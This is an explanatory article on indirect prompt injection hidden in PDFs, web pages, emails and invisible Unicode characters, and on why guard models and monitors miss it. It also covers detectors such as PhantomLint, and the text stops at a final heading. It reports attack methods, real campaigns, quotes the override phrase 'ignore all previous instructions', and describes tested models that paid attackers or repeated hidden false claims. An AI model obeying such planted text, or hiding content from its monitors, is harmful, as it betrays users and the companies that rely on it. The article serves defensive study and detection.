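# Finding harmful content hidden where AI models and their monitors pay little attention

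## How hidden instructions reach a model and who can see them

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now read web pages, emails, contracts and the output of other programs on people's behalf, and some then act on what they read. Anyone who can write in one of those places can leave an instruction there. If a model follows that instruction while working on someone else's request, the attack is called an *indirect prompt injection*, and the planted passage is its *payload*. Attackers have reason to put the payload where neither a person nor a safety filter is likely to notice it, such as deep inside a long document, in type too pale to see, or at the margin of an image.

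The company Preamble privately reported the underlying weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining prompt injection*, and the researcher Simon Willison named it "prompt injection" that September. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can exploit it without direct access to the victim's system. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and they found that text on the page influenced the model even when the user could not see it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) cites a real incident from 2025, EchoLeak, in which a poisoned email extracted sensitive data from an assistant without the user doing anything.

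### From a supplier's PDF to an action

Suppose a purchasing manager receives a thirty-page PDF brochure from a supplier and asks an AI assistant to summarize it. The assistant can also search the company's files and send email. Somebody has added a sentence to page 14, in white type on a white background, addressed to any AI system that reads the file. The sentence is an instruction to call the supplier pre-approved in the summary and to send the company's current price list to an outside address.

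Software first converts the file into a form the model can process. Anthropic gives its Claude models both an image of each page and the extracted text. OpenAI's *File inputs* guide describes the same treatment of PDFs for models that accept images, but OpenAI extracts only the text from Word and PowerPoint files. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, drops the images it has extracted from a PDF if the receiving model doesn't accept images. Text extraction generally ignores colour, so it includes the white sentence with the rest of the text.

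The application then joins the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and the contents of the brochure into one sequence. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) separates these into a trusted *prompt* and untrusted *data* from outside, and at this point the application can still distinguish the two. The sequence goes to the *target model*, which does the user's task and which the attacker wants to influence. The target model produces either text for the manager or a request to use a tool, such as to send a particular email to a particular address, and ordinary software carries out the request. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attacker as needing a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the white sentence is the source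 and the email tool is the sink. If the company removes the tool, the attacker may still get a flattering summary but will not get the price list this way.

The manager has seen an ordinary brochure and an ordinary summary. Many companies add a *monitor*, a separate classifier or model that reads the target's inputs or outputs and flags harm. A model built only for this job is a *guard model*. The monitor sees only what the engineers connected it to. It might get the extracted text without the page images, the manager's request without the brochure, or only the finished summary. If it gets only the summary, it sees a fluent, favourable paragraph about a supplier, with nothing to show where the praise came from.

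### Why a model has no boundary between data and instructions

Hidden instructions pose a problem similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for something like a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which specifies in advance which part is the command, so the database never executes the rest. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the tokens so far, and it receives a command and a quotation of a command as the same kind of input.

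Developers label parts of the sequence with role tags, which mark text as coming from the user or a tool, for example. But the role a model internally associates with a passage can depend more on the passage's style than on its tag. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, using identical web text wrapped in different role tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then labelled an entire conversation about gardening as user text. In the model gpt-oss-20b, passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning with a probability of 85%, and as user text with a probability of 2%. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data through planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it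 was highest. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the concern that, in the brochure case, a sentence that sounds like the manager may get some of the manager's authority.

A different architecture can help a model separate instructions from data. An ordinary model turns a word into the same internal vector whether the word stands in an instruction or in data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the vectors of the data so that the two differ from the start. In tests for the University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), the small open model Llama 3.1 8B did not carry out the planted instruction in 50.9% of cases, compared with 94.3% for a version with ASIDE. However, the ASIDE version preserved the text that the task required in only 75.3% of cases, compared with 92.3% for the ordinary version. Training also helps. OpenAI reports that newer models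 are less vulnerable to the bare commands that early ones often followed. These measures make a model less likely to obey planted instructions, but they don't rule it out. OpenAI wrote in December 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Attention and the "lost middle"

*Attention* is the step at which a model combines information from different parts of its input. Before producing the next token, the model gives each token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The larger a token's weight, the more it contributes to the next step of the computation, so a token with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. If token *i* gets a relevance score *s<sub>i</sub>*, its weight is exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*) divided by the sum of exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*) over all tokens *j*. The model repeats this in every layer, using several parallel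 units called heads, each with its own set of weights.

Since the total attention weight is fixed, harmless text takes weight away from harmful text. If every token scored the same, a payload of 50 tokens would get 10% of the weight in an input of 500 tokens and 0.1% in an input of 50,000. Real models score tokens differently, and a good monitor should score the harmful words higher, so the size of the effect has to be measured. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured it in guard models by taking the attention weights of the last token before the verdict, averaging them over heads and layers, and adding up the share on the harmful passage. As the input grew, this share shrank and the guard models became worse at detecting the passage.

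This finding is often confused with an older one about position. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 20 short documents, only one of which held the answer, and varied that document's position. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly with the document in first place, 53.8% with it in tenth place and 63.2% with it last. It scored 56.1% with no documents at all, so providing the documents didn't help when the answer was in tenth place. The inputs were only about 3,000 tokens long. The effect varied by model, with Claude-1.3 scoring between 55.9% and 60.1% wherever the document was placed.

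This version of the problem has mostly disappeared in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document test in October 2026 and found a gap of 2.1 points between the best and worst positions for GPT-5.2 in English. The small Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 6.8 points in English and 9.8 in Spanish. Their test was probably a little easier, because the other 19 documents were random, while Liu and colleagues used documents that were related to the question but didn't answer it. It also didn't cover very long inputs. Both studies counted correct answers to questions and did not test monitors, so they don't show whether a monitor is weakest in the middle of its input.

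### Why a payload goes unnoticed

A person or a machine can miss a payload because it never reaches them. For example, a person can't see white text on a white page, and a text-only monitor can't read a payload in an image. Improving the monitor's judgement won't help, because the payload isn't in its input.

A payload is *underweighted* when the observer receives it but gives it little weight relative to the surrounding content. Only this case is strictly a blind spot of attention. More loosely, a *blind spot* is any place, length or format in which a monitor is clearly worse at detecting payloads than it is elsewhere, whatever the cause.

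The payload can also be *misjudged*, when the observer reads it but thinks it is harmless. OpenAI cites an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, with a list of action items. The attack worked on ChatGPT in 50% of tests when the user made one specific request. OpenAI believes filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this sort because detecting one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. Misjudgement is also common in short inputs. The guard models that Chen and colleagues tested missed between 8% and 59% of unsafe samples at about 256 words, a length with little filler to explain the misses.

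Someone investigating a miss can usually tell these cases apart by first searching the monitor's logged input for the passage. If the passage is there, they can then give it to the monitor on its own. If the monitor flags the passage alone but does not flag the full file, it probably gave the passage too little weight. If it flags neither, it misjudged the passage. This test can mislead when the surrounding text changes the passage's meaning, as in a security manual that quotes an attack.

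### Recall, false alarms and attack success

Suppose a team runs 1,000 files past a monitor, 100 of them with a payload. The counts below are invented.

| | Monitor flags the file | Monitor passes the file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files with a payload | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless files | 27 | 873 | 900 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful inputs that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 27 of 900, or 3%. Payloads are rare in practice, so most of the files the monitor flags would be harmless. If five of 10,000 incoming files carried a payload, it would flag about four of them, along with about 300 harmless files.

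Either number means little without the other, because a monitor can buy recall with false alarms. The guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B has a middle category, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. On the 256-word inputs of Chen and colleagues, its strict setting had a recall of 87.9% and a false alarm rate of about 15%. Its loose setting brought false alarms down to under 4%, and recall down to 56.5%. (Their tables give "safe recall", the share of harmless inputs that the monitor judges safe; the false alarm rate is 100% minus that.)

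The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the target does what the attacker wanted. If the system flags and blocks 80 of 100 files, and the target obeys five of the 20 payloads that get through, the rate is 5% of all attempts but 25% of those that reached the target. Reports do not always specify which rate they give. A low rate can also hide another kind of damage, because a model counts as safe whether it skips a planted sentence or correctly handles it as text. In the University of Illinois tests, a published defence, DefensiveTokens, kept Llama 3.1 8B from executing 98.1% of planted instructions, but the model preserved the content that the task needed in only 46.3% of cases.

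### What the attacker has to achieve

Hiding a payload perfectly is easy and useless. The attacker needs the monitor to miss it *and* the target to read and obey it, so the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(target's input contains it) × P(monitor misses it, given that) × P(target obeys it, given both)

In the invented test, the first factor is 1 because the manager opened the brochure deliberately, so the result is 1 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. When an assistant searches a large collection itself, the search must first return the planted text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* points out that many earlier evaluations skipped this step and measured only what happens afterwards.

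The last two factors can conflict. Burying a sentence in a long file may make the monitor give it less weight, but the target has to find it in the same file. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested a similar problem with harmless tasks by placing a school mathematics problem inside up to 64,000 tokens of filler. When the filler was worked solutions to other problems, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end of the input and 8% of those placed in the middle. Three of four newer models stayed within six points of their end score under those conditions. When the filler was unanswered questions, all four scored 16 to 56 points lower in the middle, depending on the model and the length.

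Long files don't necessarily protect the target as well, because the kind of filler matters. Much of the failure came from models answering one of the surrounding problems instead. When the filler was ordinary prose from Wikipedia and the news, MiMo-v2-Flash scored two points higher in the middle than at the end, and of the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested this way, only Qwen 2.5-7B's score dropped sharply. A supplier's brochure is also ordinary prose, with few other instructions to compete with the payload.

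The attacker therefore wants the target and the monitor to process the file differently. This happens when the monitor receives less of the file than the target does. It may also happen when the monitor is much smaller than the target, because position mattered more to small models in the tests by Li and colleagues. However, those tests used general-purpose models answering questions, and a guard model looking for harm could behave differently.

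## Comparing what people see with what the model receives in documents, web pages and email

A *rendering gap* is a difference between what a person sees on screen and what software passes to the model. It arises because two programs usually process the same file. A browser or PDF reader applies the file's rules about colour, size and position when it draws the page. An *extractor*, the software that prepares text for a model, collects the words and ignores most of those rules, as happened with the white sentence in the supplier's brochure.

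Displaying a PDF's text and extracting it are separate processes by design. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that a PDF stores character codes instead of letters. The font determines which shape each code draws on the page, and a separate table determines which letter an extractor returns for it. The table lets people search and copy text set in unusual fonts, but the PDF standard doesn't require it to match the shapes. Someone can therefore build a file that displays one word and gives the extractor another. A filter that looks for hidden text won't find any in such a file, because all of its text is visible.

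### Saxton's test page

In a small test described in *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) briefly published a fake council web page about bin collections in September 2026, containing six instructions to AI assistants. Four of them reached the model as ordinary page text: one in a block hidden by the page's styling, one in white text on a white background, one in an element a single pixel in size, and one in a visible note. The other two never reached it. One was in an HTML comment, which is a note in the page's source code, and the other was in an image's *alt text*, the description that screen readers read aloud.

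The extractor kept the page's text but didn't apply its styling, so it also kept text that the styling hid from people. It left out comments and image descriptions, which don't count as page text in HTML. Whether it kept an instruction depended on where the instruction was in the file, regardless of how well it was hidden from people.

The instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent and report that the subscription was free. Saxton then asked a home-built system of agents about the bins from a phone, in a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. In all three runs, the system gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. Saxton checked afterwards and found no new files, tasks, emails or agents.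 The test covered only one page and three runs, and Saxton doesn't name the model. Saxton also restricts what an agent may do once it has read a page, rather than relying on the model to refuse next time.

### Which tools pass on which text

Comments and image descriptions do reach models in other systems. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same web pages in several common forms. One was plain text, which is what Saxton's extractor produced. Another was the HTML source, which also contains comments, image descriptions and metadata such as the summary a page supplies for link previews. A third was the raw server response, which adds the HTTP headers, lines that a server sends with a page and browsers never display.

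*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) tested ten popular extractors on Office files by putting a unique marker word in each place that can hold text and checking which words came out. In 19 kinds of place, at least one extractor returned text that people don't see in the normal view, and in 12 others, at least one dropped text that they do see. For example, python-docx drops the headers, footers and footnotes of Word files. Liu and Ming ran a similar test with 25 PDFs on ten programs that both display PDFs and extract their text, and on six pipelines that only produce text.

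| Where the text is | What passes it on |
|---|---|
| Web page: hidden by styling, colour or size | Every text extractor that Saxton tried |
| Web page: comments, image descriptions, metadata | Systems that give the model the HTML source |
| Web page: HTTP headers | Systems that give the model the raw server response |
| PDF: text drawn without ink | 9 of 10 display programs and all 6 text pipelines (Liu and Ming) |
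| PDF: font whose displayed letters differ from the stored ones | 7 of 10 display programs and all 6 text pipelines |
| PDF: replacement text for accessibility | 5 of 10 display programs and none of the 6 text pipelines |
| Word: text marked as hidden | markitdown and python-docx, among others (Li) |
| PowerPoint: image descriptions, speaker notes, hidden slides, text beyond the slide's edge | markitdown, among others |

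White and microscopic text in PDFs are examples of what Liu and Ming call hidden semantic injection. The extractors PyPDF and PDFMiner included every example of it in their output. No tool's extracted text matched its own display on all 25 files. Adobe Acrobat came closest, with nine mismatches.

A product may use a different text extractor from the one a team has on its own computers. In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) found that the tool pdftotext ignores text in a switched-off PDF layer, while ChatGPT could read it. Knowing which model a product uses isn't enough either, because the same model can receive different text through a company's web chat and through its programming interface. In one web chat product, Liu and Ming's hidden text was absent when the PDF was short but present when it was longer, possibly because the product switches from page images to extracted text.

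### Hidden commands and hidden claims

Saxton's agents recognized commands that did not belong on a page about bins. Hidden text that looks like part of the document is harder to reject. In November 2026, Howard gave Claude and Codex a PDF of an algebra quiz with five visible problems and an invisible sixth (*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, 2026). The file also contained hidden instructions to the AI, such as a request to identify itself. Neither assistant visibly followed those instructions. Both noted that the sixth problem was not on the printed page, but then solved it. Howard ran each assistant once on this version and once on a clean one.

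Larger tests with hidden statements support this. Li used a compliance report with a false security certification in hidden text. In October 2026, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot and the coding agents Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI repeated the claim without comment in all ten trials. Claude Code did so in two, and ChatGPT and Google's Antigravity never did. With these last two products, either the model noticed something odd or the software removed the hidden text before the model received it, and the results don't show which.

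Liu and Ming tested seven commercial services in March 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3. Each service's answers followed the extracted text instead of the visible page in at least 12 of the 25 types of file, and the worst service's did so in 21. A type counted if the manipulation worked in at least one of ten calls, though for most types that counted, it worked in eight or more. When they removed the manipulation and left the visible page unchanged, none of 1,260 runs produced the false content.

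Models seem better at resisting injected commands when their input includes clues about which text is visible. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 injections from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarize the pages. The models obeyed 3.9% of the time when they received plain text and 1.1% when they received the HTML source. This comparison overstates the benefit of HTML, because a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mostly on pages too long for the model. But the rate was also 1.1% with structured snapshots of the rendered page, where only 3.5% of runs failed. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still obeyed it.

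### Hidden text in real papers, web pages and email

Peer review is the best-known case. In 2025 a researcher reported 18 preprints with hidden instructions apparently meant to get a favourable review from any AI that a reviewer might use, and the organizers of the machine learning conference ICML found similar text in accepted papers. Murray found more such preprints, along with dozens of CVs containing instructions for the reader's AI to recommend the candidate. One hidden prompt was instead meant to catch reviewers who had delegated the job, by getting AI reviewers to include a particular phrase.

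On the web, hidden instructions are rare and mostly crude. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 87% were invisible to visitors, and more than half were in HTTP headers. Among those in the page, the most common disguise was text in nearly the same colour as the background. Most of the injected instructions were meant to make an AI produce garbage, forbid it to reuse the content, or reveal that a visitor was a bot, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

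Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) searched monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion pages each time but leaves out most social media. It found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives only this relative increase, so the number could still be small, and it describes the attacks as unsophisticated.

Some attackers want money. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler describes two such campaigns it had found by July 2026. One was a site posing as the documentation of a software library. It used off-screen text and metadata meant for search engines to tell AI agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments in a sandbox, and tested it with 26 models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama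 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The site showed human visitors the same payment options, so the test doesn't show how much hiding the instructions contributed to the payments.

The second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present itself as the official address. GPT-5.4 treated the site as official when given the page alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given the page alone. No model did so when Zscaler also supplied the real DeBank site.

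A single email can target both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda described such a campaign on 7 October 2026. The recipient got a password-protected attachment with the password in the message. A hidden instruction could make the assistant present the email as urgent in its inbox summary. Barracuda listed HTML comments and text hidden by styling among the usual methods of hiding instructions, but did not say how widespread the campaign was.

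Hidden text in email more often targets the filter than the assistant. *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Barracuda had identified more than a million phishing emails that used *text salting*. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, describe two examples of this kind of attack. A fake notice about cloud storage contained the text of a real Adidas newsletter at font size zero, and a fake health insurance notice contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. The recipient sees only the scam, but the filter also receives the harmless prose, which might make the whole message look legitimate. Sublime's system caught both emails. Bertiger and Wescott say the familiar kind of injection, an instruction for an AI to do something forbidden, makes up less than 1% of what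 they see.

### Why a text-only detector isn't enough

Suppose two PDFs contain the same sentence telling AI systems to ignore their instructions. An article about security prints it in black as an example, and a brochure hides it in white text. If the extractor produces identical text from both files, a detector that receives only that text has to flag both or neither, however well it is trained. In practice the surrounding text differs and gives the detector a hint, but the detector still has no direct evidence of what was visible. Google had this problem when a simple search for known phrases returned mostly research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection.

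*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) measured how much the discarded evidence helps detection. The study generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with a hidden instruction, and matched those files to harmless controls made from the same originals. On the 2,919 test files, Meta's detector PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, had a recall of 25.2%. Its published scores imply a false alarm rate of about 2%. PromptGuard mostly misclassified text it had received, since the instruction was in its input and the files were too short for length to explain the misses.

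A hybrid detector, which combined the text with features of the file such as off-page positions and tiny or white type, did far better. It caught 971 of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 4%. The results on the matched pairs imply that all but perhaps one of those false alarms were among the 973 matched controls, so the rate was about 8% on files built to resemble the attacks and close to zero on the rest. File features alone gave F1 scores (a combined measure of recall and precision) of only 0.50 and 0.65, compared with 0.96 for the hybrid.

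The files were generated from a known set of templates, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim that the detector would do as well on real ones. On one hiding method that they had left out of training, the detector ranked the injected file above its control in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. A simple word-frequency model scored perfectly on the test files because it had learned markers that the generator left behind.

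Murray's tool PhantomLint compares the extracted text with the rendered page. It first searches each block of text for wording similar to a short list of typical injection phrases. If it finds any, it renders the part of the page where the block should appear and reads the text in that image with optical character recognition (OCR). Words in the extracted block that OCR doesn't find count as hidden. PhantomLint raises an alarm only if the hidden words overlap with the suspicious wording, so it can ignore visible examples of injections and harmless hidden labels.

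| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, extracted text only | 25.2% of 973 generated PDFs | about 2% of 1,946 generated PDFs |
| Hybrid detector of Thienpreecha and Subramanian | 99.8% of the same files | 4.0% of the same files |
| PhantomLint (Murray) | 113 of 113 real documents | 0.09% of 3,257 ICML papers |

PhantomLint also found the prompt in all 26 documents that Murray made to cover different methods of hiding, including a manipulated font. Its perfect score on real documents is limited evidence of how well it works, because Murray found all of them except 17 of the known preprints by searching Google for typical injection phrases, and PhantomLint looks for much the same phrases. Its recall on instructions with unusual wording is unknown.

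The false alarm rate is more convincing, since it comes from a large set of ordinary papers that Murray didn't select by their wording. PhantomLint flagged three of them, all because of OCR errors. But it found no hidden prompts, even though the ICML organizers had reported some in accepted papers. Murray doesn't establish whether the authors had removed them before publication or PhantomLint missed them.

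### Checking a file

The same comparison works as a procedure for any team that feeds outside files to a model.

1. Extract the text with the software that the product really uses. To learn what that software passes on, make harmless files with a different invented word in each possible place, as Li did, and see which words come out.
2. Render the file as its reader would see it and apply OCR to the result.
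3. Compare the two texts in small regions. On a whole page, a visible copy of a phrase can mask a hidden one. Look for differences in both directions, because a missing footer can change an answer as much as an added sentence.
4. Remove the text that people can't see, or flag it for a person or a second detector.

Rendering is slow. PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, even though it applies OCR only to suspicious passages. Li's defence for Office files, Prism, reads most visibility rules directly from the file in about half a millisecond and renders only the unclear cases. For web pages, the pipeline in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) removes hidden and off-screen elements before a search system indexes the page. Such rules cover only the tricks their developers anticipated. In the PDF extractor OpenDataLoader, 11 of Liu and Ming's 25 manipulations, including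 the altered font, got past the filters for hidden text.

No comparison will catch an instruction that everyone can see, like Saxton's sixth. OCR can also read type that is too faint for people, and the comparison would then count that type as visible, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast regions first. A comparison that only looks for missing words will also miss a change in their order. For example, Li built a slide that displays "Contractor indemnifies Client", and some extractors return the three words in reverse. Numbers need their own check because a spreadsheet cell can store 1,000,000 and display $1,000, and six of the seven spreadsheet extractors that Li tested return the stored figure. Invisible Unicode characters also need a separate check.

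False alarms come mainly from ordinary office files. In Li's sample of 2,229 real files, most of them from government sources, 71% of presentations had speaker notes, 7% of Word documents had hidden text and 6% of spreadsheets had a hidden sheet. A rule that flagged all of this would flag most presentations. Requiring the hidden text to look like an instruction, as PhantomLint does, eliminates nearly all such alarms, but would miss a hidden false claim like the certification in Li's report. When one false fact could do damage, such as in approving a supplier, removing everything the reader can't see is safer.

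Removing text that fails the comparison also removes some useful accessibility text. Replacement text in a PDF passes if it matches the words on the page. An image description usually fails because the page shows its content only as a picture. Without the description, a model that can't process images may have no other source for what a chart contains. A team that needs these descriptions can keep them, label them as text the reader didn't see, and apply the instruction check to them separately.

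## Checking for invisible characters and steganography

Text can also be invisible because of its characters, whatever the file's colours and layout. Unicode, the standard that gives every character in the world's writing systems a number, includes characters that don't appear on screen. Some control how neighbouring letters join or which way a line runs. The best-known group, the Tags block, has an invisible counterpart for each printable ASCII character (the basic English letters, digits and punctuation). Unicode created the block to mark the language of a text but has since largely abandoned that use.

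Fonts rarely have shapes for these characters, so the screen shows nothing. But a model's *tokenizer*, the software that cuts text into tokens, converts whatever character numbers it receives, so a string can contain a sentence that the model processes but a person can't see. Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* traces the use of tag characters against language models to the researcher Riley Goodside, who made it public in January 2024. The technique is now usually called *ASCII smuggling*.

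Tag characters are one of several kinds of invisible character. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 characters that Unicode classes as "Control" or "Format" in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. It kept 130 as invisible but warned that some may show up in other programs. Those two classes don't include the 256 *variation selectors*, which change how certain characters look but have no visible effect on ordinary letters. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) used variation selectors to get past models' safety training.

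Human approval doesn't help if the approval screen hides the same characters. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard in which each tool has a description that the model reads and the user may approve. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared eight ways of planting instructions in these descriptions, and only the one that used tag characters escaped human review.

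### Steganography and encryption

*Steganography* hides the existence of a message, while *encryption* leaves the message visible but unreadable without a key. Encryption can also get an instruction past a filter if the target model can decrypt it. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports this happening with the assistant Grok.

Invisible characters are a weak kind of steganography because a program that lists each character's numeric code finds them immediately. Word choice can also hide a message using only ordinary characters, with one synonym standing for 0 and another for 1. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) compares the two methods for a harmless purpose, marking assignment texts to catch students who paste in a model's answer. It favors invisible tag characters because they leave the teacher's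 wording intact.

### How often models follow invisible instructions

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, gave five models 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to give a different answer from the correct one. Half the instructions used tag characters and half used a code made of zero-width characters, which normally control line breaks and the joining of letters. There were four conditions:

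- no hint
- a hint in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that certain characters carried a hidden instruction
- full decoding rules in the system prompt
- full decoding rules, with a hidden instruction that also told the model to ignore all earlier ones

Each model did the test with and without a tool for running Python code. Graves counted only answers that gave the hidden answer alone.

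| Model | Followed the hidden instruction, no tool | With the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

These averages overstate the danger from an ordinary document, since three of the four conditions included a hint. Without a hint or a tool, no model followed the instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, the rates ranged from 0 to 11%. With both, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction written in tag characters. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of those in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters. Graves suspects that the companies' tokenizers treat the characters differently, but didn't test this.

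The tool matters because a short program can easily do the decoding, which is hard for a model working from tokens alone. Models that complied when they had the tool had typically written such a program. The hint matters because the model first has to realize there is something to decode. An attacker who controls only a web page or an email can't put a hint in the system prompt, and a visible hint on the page would reveal the hiding place. The hinted results are more relevant to systems in which an attacker also controls something the model trusts, such as a tool description.

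Graves also reports that the aggressive wording "ignore all previous instructions" made Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 comply less often, and Claude Sonnet 4 more often (59.6%, against 43.7% with milder wording). The comparison isn't fair, because the aggressive wording always came with full decoding rules, whereas the average for the mild wording appears to include runs without hints. The rules may therefore explain Sonnet's increase.

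A particular product can be unsafe even when the average rate is low. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes how the coding agent Amp interpreted invisible tag characters as instructions until its maker, Sourcegraph, fixed the flaw. A demonstration like this shows that the attack can work, but not how often it does.

Concealment by encoding only works if the target can decode the message, so the risk grows with capability. GPT-4o-mini was nearly immune, probably because it couldn't do the decoding even when told how. Capability isn't the only factor, since GPT-5.2 is newer than Claude Sonnet 4 and complied much less. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and their compliance rates may not hold for current models. The need for decoding also suggests a weakness in monitors. If a small monitor can't decode a passage that the large target behind it can, the monitor can't read the payload, even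 if it pays more attention to the passage.

### The October 2026 invoice emails

On 22 October 2026 Sublime Security observed invoice fraud emails that carried an invisible instruction for AI agents. Sublime's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the company's account of the campaign, dated 26 October, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) relays the details. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and seemed to come from a founder or chief executive of their own company. They contained a fake invoice for about $88,000 in the name of a real cybersecurity firm, a discount about to expire and a made-up earlier conversation.

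The hidden instruction was for an agent to forward the email and its PDF to an address at the target company, apparently one for the staff who pay invoices. The attackers wrote the instruction in tag characters and also hid it with the page's styling. The forwarded invoice would have looked like internal mail, and someone might then have paid it.

Trent describes no case in which an agent obeyed and forwarded the message, so it is unknown whether any did. Sublime tried the message on several models, which Trent doesn't name. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognized the injection and recommended reporting the email. The models that included the text had evidently decoded it without a hint, which Graves's models almost never did without tools. But repeating an instruction in a summary doesn't show that a model would carry it out.

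The campaign was also unusual because it targeted assistants instead of filters. Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026) that almost all the prompt injections Sublime was seeing targeted AI security tools.

### Messages hidden in word choice and in pixels

An instruction hidden in word choice would be useless against most targets, because they would need the attacker's codebook to read it. The method is more of a concern in a model's output, where a compromised agent could leak a password inside an innocent-looking answer to someone who has the codebook.

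*STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tested defences against hidden messages, using answers generated by two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Messages were hidden in the choice of synonyms in 104 answers, and software then reworded the text. When it reworded every answer, the receiver could fully recover only one message. When it reworded only the answers flagged by a detector set to a false alarm rate of about 1%, the receiver recovered 103. A more sensitive setting stopped more messages but also changed 35 of 104 clean answers.

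Only the rewording worked. A better detector may not be possible for every method, because some methods leave the statistics of the text unchanged, so a detector that sees only the text can't find the message. A team seriously worried about this channel would have to reword everything. Rewording can change facts as well as style, and the receiver may still recover part of the message.

Content hidden in an image is usually stored in the low-order bits of its pixel values. A typical image stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as eight-bit numbers from 0 to 255. Changing the lowest bit changes the value by one, which nobody can see, and the lowest bits of many pixels can store a text. A vision model doesn't normally read this text, because it converts patches of pixels into vectors that represent shapes and colours, and ordinary training doesn't teach it to assemble single bits into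 letters.

An attack therefore works only if the exact pixel values survive until the image reaches the target, the target has a code tool or some other way to extract the bits, and it has instructions to look for them. *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a jailbreak in which text sent with the image directed the model to the hidden content.

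*Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors for hidden data in images against 12 hiding methods. Detection took milliseconds and was nearly perfect when the test images resembled the training images and used the same hiding method. It was much less accurate with a new image collection or an unfamiliar method. Defenders usually don't know the attacker's method, so the near-perfect scores are a poor guide to how well the detectors would work on real uploads.

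### Cleaning text and images

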